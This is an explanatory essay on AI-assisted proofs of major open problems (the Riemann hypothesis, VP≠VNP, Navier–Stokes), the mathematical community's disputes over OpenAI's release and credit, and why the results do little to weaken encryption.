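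The Euler equations describe an idealised fluid without internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include that friction. OpenAI's September proof used an outside force to make the flow break down. The November proof needs no outside force, so it is a stronger result.

Tao notes that the new Navier–Stokes proof follows a path that experts had expected. The first step is to use numerical calculation to find a flow that almost satisfies the equations and repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The second is to prove that an exact solution lies close to this approximation. Carrying out this plan takes great technical skill, but people had already thought of it. The result therefore supports the view of AI as a powerful partner for experts, but is weaker evidence on whether AI can find a strategy of its own.

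The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a bigger surprise, at least in its timing. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The proof came within months of both forecasts. Wu had thought the October results came about a year early, a gap that now looks small.

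The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts against one explanation of AI's earlier success. Melanie Matchett Wood had pointed out that AI could disprove the unit distance conjecture partly because nearly everyone was trying to prove it, so few people looked for a counterexample. Almost everyone believed the Riemann hypothesis too, but they were right, and generations of experts had tried to prove it, so AI's success can't have come from trying the side others had neglected. Gowers's bet in May that AI would soon solve problems nobody could dismiss as easier than they looked has held up much better.

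Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result with Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that became a symbol of machine creativity in Go. Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in what may be the hardest kind of thinking. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because Alpöge guided the search. A draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, also claims to prove the hypothesis, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If the draft is correct, at least one person will have proved the hypothesis alone.

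It is also not yet clear whether the AI-assisted proof contains the new mathematics people had expected. After a very early look, Tao thought it seemed to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with symmetry. That would make the proof an enormous recombination of existing theory. But Kai Williams considers it too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that other fields can use. He also warns against drawing conclusions about intelligence in general, since models that solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

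### VP and VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP, and it comes down to comparing two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number.

For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger grid, each product multiplies one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all the possible products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. A 10-by-10 grid has 3,628,800 such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant quickly, but nobody knew a fast way to find the permanent.

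Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that there is none, if a method may only add and multiply. Anthropic's theorem proves this for an n-by-n grid by showing that any such method needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, this is the same as n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3):

| n | Minimum number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | n² |
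| 2²⁷, about 134 million | n³ |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | n¹⁰ |

The power keeps growing, so no fixed power of n is enough. But it grows slowly, and the best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations, so the true difficulty could be much greater. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two proofs used similar techniques.

For decades, one of the main approaches had been Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses advanced algebraic geometry. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it. The proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a tool by Volker Strassen. One case needs an argument about rank, a measure of how much independent information a grid contains. The other uses diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick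 in the book". It builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

Although these ingredients are familiar, Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports his view and adds that Lean had checked Anthropic's whole proof, but nobody had yet done so by hand. Gur's assessment is compatible with Fortnow's list of ingredients because, as with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, old tools solved a problem that experts had expected to require new ones. "Only recombination" is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stop short of the hardest problems.

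It is harder to say how close the result brings AI to solving P versus NP. Fortnow thinks that problem "remains far out of reach for man or machine", because methods limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. One sign of this is that a computer can use random numbers to test quickly whether such a method ever gives a nonzero answer, while the corresponding question for a simple circuit of logical operations is NP-hard. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford also expects P versus NP to need new methods. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ rose only from 95% to 96%, but he would not rule out an AI proof within days or within a year.

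### A trial by outside researchers

AI companies chose and announced most of the results discussed so far. But on the same day as the two VP proofs, outside researchers Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a result on minimum spanning trees that came mainly from a public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A minimum spanning tree connects all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, such as the cheapest set of cables that links a group of towns.

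Their method takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The best earlier method without randomness took longer by a factor that grows with the network but stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. The saving has no practical importance, but removing that factor had been a major open problem for decades. Moshkovitz had worked on it for about two years.

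Khanna, Putterman and Song write that AI generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the argument carefully and made it simpler and clearer. This one success shows that people outside the companies can get results of this kind, but not how often the model fails. One of the complaints about October does not apply to it, because the people who published the proof made sure they understood it first.

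## What did mathematicians object to in the release, and what were the replies?

OpenAI published the proofs in October and left most of the work of understanding them to others. Aaronson wrote the next day that hardly any of the proofs seemed to have a human reader who understood them, and that "the race to do so has just started". Many mathematicians' objections were about this reversal of the usual order, in which understanding a proof comes before publishing it. Some mathematicians went further and argued that OpenAI should not have attempted the problems at all. OpenAI was already in a weak position because it had clashed with two mathematicians in September over credit for the Navier–Stokes result.

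### Authors, journals and open access

Henry Wilton wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that if OpenAI had wanted to destroy the mathematical community, the release would have been "a great way to go about it". He complained, among other things, that the manuscripts list no human authors, which to him implies that mathematics is no longer a human activity.

The best defence of leaving people's names off the manuscripts is that mathematicians expect anyone named as an author to understand the argument, to have checked it themselves and to take full responsibility for it. If nobody at OpenAI could do that for a given manuscript, a person's name on it would have misled readers. But that would also mean the company published work that no individual could vouch for. In August, a spokesperson had told Scientific American that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of that month's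 ten results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The October README set a lower standard, warning that some results "could have issues".

Naming a company on the title page also hides who did what. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by a Belgian researcher, had already pointed out that readers of the September paper could not tell where the strategy came from, what OpenAI's researchers had contributed or what the AI agents had done.

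Wilton also complained that OpenAI does not submit its results to journals, which he thinks makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest them. This complaint is weaker, because journals rely on volunteer referees and are already "confronting an explosion in AI-coauthored submissions", according to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which opposes AI companies' influence on mathematics. Another 700 papers would have made that worse. But OpenAI could have asked its mathematicians to learn the proofs in a few of the most important manuscripts, and submitted those.

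Wilton was half right about failures, since OpenAI said how many problems it attempted but not how it chose them. Mathematicians have made their papers free to read under the Open Access movement, and Wilton's last complaint was that companies use that work to train hugely valuable models, which he sees as a "basic financial injustice".

One reply is that open access exists so that anyone can use the papers, and that OpenAI also made its own results free to read. This addresses permission but not who profits, because the model that can produce more such results was still private. A week before the release, the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) relayed a possible remedy, writing that AI companies would help mathematics more if they gave all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

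### What the advisory group had asked for

Capucci was summarising advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the independent group that OpenAI said it had consulted. The group grew out of an earlier protest, in which 25 Fields Medal winners declared that AI companies' pursuit of benchmarks was "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics (Torres, 2026, *No. 025*). OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians set up an independent group instead and invited others to join.

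AGMAI, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) responds to what he calls "a torrent of misinformation" about its independence. The members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. Hairer adds that representing the interests of all mathematicians is hard and that the group may do a terrible job of it.

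OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on 21 September that the company's new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but gave no details of the results. As its first task, the advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and it received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, set out the group's advice and reported that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported it.

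The group's advice depends on whether anyone understands the paper. The group advises a mathematician who fully understands it to follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. For papers that nobody yet understands, the group has a longer list of demands, but journal submission is not among them, which further weakens Wilton's complaint. The table compares these demands, and the group's more general requests, with what OpenAI did.

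| What the group asked AI companies to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released hundreds a week later |
| Cite the sources of related ideas, and write proofs in a conventional, readable style | Published many manuscripts that experts found hard to read, and promised improvements in future releases |
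| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for citation and revision |
| For every result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing power |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly how far each has got | Supplied Lean code for fewer than half the manuscripts |
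| Explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, but no account of how it chose them |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, and let existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without saying who would decide |

OpenAI said only that it had "drawn on" the advice, which is a fair description. It fully met the request for speed and partly met most of the others.

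Some of the requests conflict. A company that publishes as soon as possible has less time to track down sources and rewrite proofs, and OpenAI had only a week after the advice appeared. The group said companies could publish without a Lean formalization if it would take too long, provided they disclosed this. It was less lenient about bad writing, because language models make it easy to improve a first draft, and it wanted companies to do that work rather than leave it to mathematicians. Lance Fortnow's rewritten Unique Games proof suggests that this request was reasonable. OpenAI could also have published the finished manuscripts first and the others in later batches.

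### Should AI companies attempt these problems at all?

The day after the release, AHM published a short statement condemning it: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." AHM said the release does not advance the subject and is "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (*Statements*, 2026), and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The association had announced itself less than a month earlier. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) gives the association's main goal as protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Anyone can join for free, but members must publicly commit not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. A further commitment, to avoid AI in core mathematical work, is optional.

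AHM accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the advisory group's position. The group had opened its advice by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI had not stopped. But the group also asked any company with significant results to release them as soon as possible. OpenAI already had more than 100, so keeping them secret would also have gone against the advice. Aaronson described the results as released "on the recommendation of" the group, which is true of the publication but not of the testing.

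Aaronson noted that people on social media had widely mocked the sentence about nobody asking for the work. He imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy putting the same objection to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of astonishing formulas. He called it "totally untenable" to say that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their open problems with AI, and gave three reasons:

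- It offers no argument that holding back would serve the public, as opposed to the careers of some mathematicians.
- It violates the principle that mathematical problems are there for absolutely anyone to try, even a hated corporation.
- Nobody could enforce it once anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription has the same capabilities.

Aaronson still wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press the companies to behave better, above all in controlling the pace of AI development and preventing a catastrophe.

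His reasons are convincing against the idea that open problems belong to mathematicians, but less so against the advisory group's narrower request, which was about models that the rest of the profession cannot use. Someone can welcome AI solutions and still object when one company uses a private model to solve hundreds of problems before anyone else has the tool. If that tool will soon be available to everyone, as Aaronson expects, then waiting would have done the public little harm and let mathematicians solve some of the problems. OpenAI might have lost more by waiting, because Anthropic was working on similar problems.

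OpenAI's own defence is that it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. A company has to find out what a model can do before releasing it, though not necessarily by using famous open problems. It could use secret questions like those in First Proof, but most of those were too small to show whether a model could prove something like the Unique Games Conjecture.

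AHM's call to stop working with OpenAI also raises a practical problem. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, a position paper from before the release, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) warn that blanket bans will not permanently stop the use of AI in research and may push it into less open settings. A boycott of one company is milder than a ban on AI, but it could have a similar effect. By talking to the company, the advisory group got OpenAI to publish some information that it had not published in August, such as the number of problems attempted. AHM's supporters can reply that OpenAI disregarded the group's first request.

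Terence Tao posted the statement by AHM (2026) on his widely read blog on 7 October, but he labelled it a guest post and added only a note about converting the file with AI. Two weeks earlier he had hosted AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in the same way. AGMAI advises OpenAI and AHM wants mathematicians to leave it, so hosting a statement doesn't show that Tao agrees with it. In his own writing that summer, he asked how mathematicians would cope with a glut of proofs but did not call for a boycott.

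### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The distrust behind some of these reactions goes back to 8 September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. A few hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had published his results with Levent Alpöge, along with an account of his dealings with the company.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working together for most of a year. Alpöge is employed by Anthropic, but both men described the project as personal. They were extending a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who construct flows that break down under an outside force. They used several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On 15 August they had a breakthrough on related equations, including the Euler equations. Rumours spread that Anthropic had solved a major problem.

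By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt on the problem only after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether its model had trained on or had access to the Codex sessions where he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer when he asked again about training.

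Buckmaster reported two offers from OpenAI. In one, he would publish his Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, he alone, without Alpöge, would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. Torres quotes Buckmaster's recollection that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had found it "so annoying" that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both.

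OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort. It heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. The agents had the proof by 5 September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported the same day that the company denied any ties to the other research, and Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that it denied all the allegations. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026), OpenAI maintains that nothing Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could have influenced the model.

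Even if OpenAI saw none of the unpublished work, the rumour suggested that problems of this kind were within reach, which is useful to know before spending several million dollars on computing. Alpöge had the same kind of advantage with the ten August problems.

The accounts differ on whether the company learned anything more specific. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that the proof used a smooth outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that route. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work on outside forces, and Quanta Magazine reported that the agents relied on it heavily, so the agents could have found the route there. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, after the breakthrough, so the dates don't settle the question. Independent investigators would need the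 company's training records to answer it. The Lean proof can't answer it either. The mathematician Olga Holtz wrote, in a post that Torres quotes, that such a check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about one of its August results. Torres relays a report that Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe Astra's solution to the soficity problem drew on their conversations with ChatGPT about it. This suspicion, too, is unproven. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio made a milder criticism, telling Scientific American that he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, but that the company's "big PR machine" cared more about sounding impressive than about complete accuracy.

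Thom also wrote the position paper on AI in research with two co-authors. Two of its principles apply directly to such cases: unpublished research must be protected by default, and nobody may exploit privileged access to other people's research information. Thom has a personal interest in the matter, but clear rules could also help the companies. If OpenAI could have shown Buckmaster that it never trains on researchers' drafts, it could have quickly answered his most damaging question.

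### Students and careers

In his October reaction for Proofs and Prompts, Henry Bradford worried most about the next generation. He pointed out that people need a great deal of time and effort to become good enough at mathematics to contribute anything new, and feared that bright young people might no longer have a reason to put in that work. He still hoped AI could enrich human understanding, but thought mathematicians would first have to agree on a realistic path for a young scholar to become established.

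Leading mathematicians had been discussing such fears before the release. Some met at OpenAI's offices in early August for a summit about what people would do if AI left them behind, according to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Daniel Litt saw a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

People have traditionally acquired that expertise partly by working on open problems. Wilton calls these problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, because they give the subject structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A student who proves a small case of a famous conjecture learns the field and produces a thesis. If a model proves the whole conjecture first, the student can still learn from the problem, but the thesis loses much of its value.

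András Juhász of the University of Oxford gives the strongest reply to this view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits he fears for his job like everyone else, but thinks many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of mathematical research. In his view, mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not keep problems unsolved just because they are used to working that way. He wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both together.

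Juhász and Wilton disagree less than they seem to, because both care about human understanding. Juhász is surely right that proving a theorem adds to public knowledge. Wilton argues that people develop their understanding by working on problems, and that a supply of finished answers does not replace that work. Aaronson makes a related argument for keeping people involved, as he expects practical benefits from the October results if and when the relevant mathematicians have understood the new ideas in them.

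Wilton expected to need months to check and digest the solved problems he cares about. He named three and said there were at least ten others. If one specialist takes three months over thirteen problems, the 372 families would take one person about seven years, or about thirty people three months. This estimate is very rough, and each result needs a reader who knows the right field, but it shows that the October release alone would not overwhelm a profession with thousands of members. Tao's "proof abundance" becomes a problem if such releases keep coming. Assuming that the October results came from the model OpenAI began training on 28 August, it produced all of them in under six weeks.

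On 19 October, as PhD application deadlines approached, a group of researchers in symplectic geometry published advice for applicants, Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They accept AI as a tool but insist that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting. In the introduction, they describe PhD students as the people AI in mathematics affects most, professionally and psychologically, and concede that the guidelines "may soon be obsolete".

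### What institutions did next

In June, before the release, the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the problems AI creates for research. The release made these problems more urgent, and a summit at Harvard on 22 and 23 October produced more specific proposals.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry took part in the summit behind Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which makes seven top recommendations. Several address Bradford's worry. According to the report, universities and funding agencies should prioritize training and supporting people early in their careers, and universities must change their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work shifts. If AI makes proofs plentiful, for example, a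 hiring committee could give more credit to someone who explains an important proof clearly or maintains a library of formal ones. The report also suggests changes to hiring and review that departments can make immediately, but warns that these may temporarily add to staff workloads.

The summit took almost the opposite position to AHM on relations with AI companies. It recommended sustained partnerships between universities, industry and government, provided that mathematicians guide them and that they put people first, especially trainees. It also recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it, with experts in each subject guiding the construction of formal libraries. These aims are sensible, but none of the seven recommendations specifies a deadline or a sum of money.

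In its October announcement, OpenAI promised "a series of workshops, conferences, and special programs" about major results from AI. But the advisory group had asked companies to fund grants or conferences managed by outside nonprofit institutions, as Alonso (2026) explains in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*. If OpenAI chose the topics and speakers itself, it would influence which of its results mathematicians studied and how they judged them. The group's principles rule this out because they require human understanding to develop in an "organic and community led" way.

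In response to criticism, the organisers of the "Mathathon" at the California Institute of Technology replaced its open problems with a search for clearer proofs of old theorems. The same format would suit the October manuscripts, which contain hundreds of theorems that need better proofs.

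## Do the published results weaken the assumptions behind encryption?

None of the theorems in the October release gives a way to read encrypted messages. But encryption depends on beliefs about which problems are hard, and nobody has proved the most important of these beliefs. On 5 October, the day before the release, two researchers working from a proof by an internal Anthropic model refuted two other beliefs about hardness that computer scientists had trusted for decades.

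### The problems that protect messages

In secret-key encryption, the sender and the recipient use the same key, so they have to agree on it beforehand. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without doing so. Each side publishes one key and keeps a matching private key secret. A browser uses a website's public key to check the site's signature and to agree on a shared secret key for the rest of the connection. Anyone could in principle work out a private key from the matching public key, so the system is safe only if doing so takes far too long.

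Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the first practical system, RSA, in 1977. Its secret is a pair of large primes, and their product is public. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds on paper, but finding the primes from 8,633 takes longer. The product in a real RSA key has more than 600 digits.

A second family of systems uses discrete logarithms. Dividing 3⁷ by 17 leaves a remainder of 11. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover the exponent 7 from 3, 17 and 11. Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the remainders with points on a curve and uses a fixed rule to combine two points at a time. The secret key is the number of copies of a starting point that must be combined to produce the public point. On P-256, a widely used curve, the standard attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

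The third family uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Someone picks a grid point, moves a short distance away from it and publishes the new position. An attacker has to find the original point. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions.

| Family | What an attacker must recover | Typical use | Could a large quantum computer break it? |
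|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Two primes, from their product | Website certificates | Yes |
| Elliptic curves | How many copies of a point produced another point | Browsers, Signal, WhatsApp, Bitcoin | Yes |
| Lattices | A grid point, from a position near it | Newer standards such as ML-KEM | No practical method is public |

The last column shows why lattices have become important. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way to factor numbers on a quantum computer, and a similar method finds discrete logarithms. No quantum computer can yet do this at the sizes used in encryption, but an adversary could store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Cryptographers therefore began developing post-quantum methods, meant to resist quantum computers. Some of these methods failed against ordinary computers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes one, SIKE, which had passed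 early rounds of testing by the US standards agency NIST before a 2022 attack broke it in about an hour on a standard PC.

### Why NP-hardness is not enough

Cryptographers trust factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems because many capable people have tried to solve them quickly and failed. Proving that any of these problems has no fast solution would also prove that P and NP differ, so it is at least as hard as settling the field's most famous open question. The day after the release, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the October results gets anyone closer to settling that question.

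Proving only that breaking a system is NP-hard would not show that the system is secure, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no method is fast on every input unless P equals NP. A problem can be NP-hard even if some method quickly solves all but one in a million inputs of a certain size. A system that chose its keys at random from inputs of that size would give nearly everyone a breakable key. Encryption needs average-case hardness, which means that the inputs a key generator typically produces have to be hard.

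In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a public-key system on the adding-up puzzle, which researchers call Subset Sum. The puzzle is NP-hard, but their system needed lists of numbers with a hidden pattern so that the holder of the secret key could solve the puzzle. In 1982 Shamir showed that attackers could exploit the pattern too, which broke the system without making the general puzzle any easier.

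Factoring probably isn't NP-hard. Anyone can check that 8,633 has no prime factor below 50 if they are shown its prime factors, 89 and 97. When a number does have a prime factor below 50, a list of its prime factors proves that too. If a problem with short evidence for both "yes" and "no" answers were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short evidence for its "no" answers, which most researchers doubt. The same argument applies to discrete logarithms.

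Lattice problems come closest to connecting the two kinds of hardness. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving certain random lattice problems is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of another lattice problem, where an approximate answer is enough. This is an advantage over RSA, but it still relies on an assumption, because nobody has proved that those worst cases are hard. The guarantee is also weak or absent at the sizes deployed systems use, so engineers choose key sizes mainly by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

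### Minicrypt

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which problems turn out to be hard.

| World | What is true there | What encryption is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP has a fast method, or close to it | Only with keys as long as the messages |
| Heuristica | Some inputs are hard, but typical ones are easy | Same as above |
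| Pessiland | Typical inputs can be hard, but nobody can create a hard one together with its answer | Same as above |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Secret-key encryption with short keys |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret in public | Secret-key and public-key encryption |

A proof that P and NP differ would not make encryption safe. In the hypothetical world called Heuristica, the two classes can differ, yet every randomly chosen key is weak. In another, called Pessiland, random puzzles are hard even for the person who needs the answer to use as a key.

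According to AI Frontiers, cryptographers and complexity theorists broadly agree that the first three worlds are unlikely. There are many ways to scramble data thoroughly, and it would be surprising if all of them were easy to undo. Public-key encryption is less certain to be secure, because only a few highly structured operations are suitable for it and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in the article, could imagine aliens breaking public-key cryptography but not secret-key methods, which he called "so much nonlinear muddle".

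In Minicrypt, people could still encrypt a hard disk or sign a software update. The signatures would have to differ in kind from today's RSA and elliptic-curve ones, but such signatures exist. Strangers, however, could no longer start a private conversation online. Two Signal users might have to meet and scan a code from each other's phones. For ordinary browsing, an intermediary could give a key to both the browser and the website, much as a SIM card already holds a secret shared with a phone company. The intermediary could then read the traffic, and a government could demand that it do so.

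People could also end up in much the same position without any proof that public-key encryption is impossible. NIST estimates that replacing an algorithm throughout the world's software takes 10 to 20 years. If researchers kept breaking new systems faster than engineers could install them, it would hardly matter that a secure one might exist.

### October theorems with alarming names

A few days after the release, Aaronson told readers who kept asking about applications that he was not aware of "any direct practical implications of any of these results". His example was a new method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. For n data points, the old method takes about n log n steps. The new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". With a billion data points, that saves roughly one step in three trillion, ignoring constants.

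He had no patience with people who dismissed the results for this reason, since mathematics often becomes useful long after it is proved. His statement is consistent with the individual theorems, but it covers only present applications, not what the model might find if someone asked it to attack a cipher.

"Deterministic polynomial factorization over prime fields", a paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, is about factoring polynomials, while RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring whole numbers. For example, if the only numbers are the remainders 0 to 4 after division by 5, then x² + 1 factors into (x + 2)(x + 3). People have had fast methods for such problems for more than fifty years, but those methods required the computer to make random choices. The new theorem removes that requirement, which doesn't help attackers because they could always make random choices. In all that time, nobody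 has found a way to turn a fast method for polynomials into one for whole numbers.

"Exact quantum factoring over a fixed finite gate set" does concern whole numbers. Shor's method can fail on a particular run, whereas an exact method always succeeds. The difference is small for a codebreaker, who can immediately check the proposed factors by multiplying them and rerun the method if they are wrong. If a run works half the time, the chance that ten runs all fail is about one in a thousand.

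No quantum computer is yet large enough to break RSA. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) cites an estimate that breaking a 3,072-bit RSA key would take 2,043 logical qubits. These are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each of which usually requires many physical qubits. The paper also cites an earlier estimate of 2,124 for elliptic curves, which it aims to reduce. A large cut in such figures would bring the danger closer, but a guarantee that the attack will succeed does not. *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) likewise rejects reports that the release would hasten "Q-day", the day when quantum computers can break popular encryption.

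The faster method for Subset Sum is more of an attack on a hard problem, since it lowers the worst-case running time from about 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n). But the widely deployed public-key systems don't rely on Subset Sum, and the new bound would probably change nothing even for a system that did. Designers care about random lists, and for typical hard ones Nick Howgrave-Graham and Antoine Joux had already published a method in 2010 that takes only about 2^(0.34n) steps. The October theorem is impressive because it covers every list, but a codebreaker only needs a method that works on typical ones.

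The Unique Games theorem, by contrast, shows that more problems are NP-hard, so it gives attackers no new method. It also does little to help designers of encryption schemes, because it shows only that telling nearly solvable games from nearly unsolvable ones is hard in the worst case. Designers would need a way to produce games that are hard on average, each with a hidden solution that the key's owner knows.

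Two other results, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, are about how primes are spread out. RSA uses primes, but knowing roughly how many there are below some limit does not reveal which two were multiplied to make a particular number. Attackers also did not need to wait for a proof. Anyone with a factoring method that was fast if the Riemann hypothesis was true could have run it and seen whether it worked.

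The theorem L = BPL does not make a randomly chosen key any easier to predict. It means that programs with very little memory can solve the same problems without coin flips as with them, and doing so does not involve guessing the results of somebody else's coin flips.

### The August result on lattices

One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August is more closely connected to encryption than any of these. It concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. OpenAI described it as "a foundational lattice question related to post-quantum cryptography". Aaronson named it as one of the notable results in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, and Yuen was struck that the proof needed no unproved assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture.

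The theorem is about approximate answers. If the nearest grid point is at distance 1, an answer within a factor of 5 is any grid point at distance 5 or less. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing an answer within certain factors is NP-hard, but those factors grew more slowly than any fixed power of n, the number of dimensions. The August result extends this to a factor that grows like a fixed power of n.

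This is another hardness result, so it cannot weaken lattice encryption. It also doesn't show that such encryption is safer, for two reasons. First, a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy in typical cases. Second, the position used in encryption is unusually close to a grid point, because the person who created it put it there, and an attacker may be able to use that fact.

The August theorem also doesn't reach the range of factors that matters for encryption. The theorems that connect random lattice problems to worst cases, like Ajtai's, need hardness for factors larger than the square root of n. From about that size up, both "yes" and "no" answers to the corresponding question have short evidence, as they do for factoring, so a proof of NP-hardness would have consequences that most researchers consider implausible. Further progress of the same kind is therefore unlikely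 to reach the range that encryption needs.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The two hypotheses disproved on 5 October concern problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −8, −3, 1, 2 and 9, the numbers −3, 1 and 2 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The second problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every pair of junctions in a road network. The textbook methods take about n³ steps for n junctions.

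People had improved on both methods, but never by a fixed power of n. Under the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, no method could solve the first problem with an exponent below 2 or the second with an exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, for whole numbers that are not too large.

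Anthropic's Claude discovered the method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, worked out further consequences and took full responsibility for the paper. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

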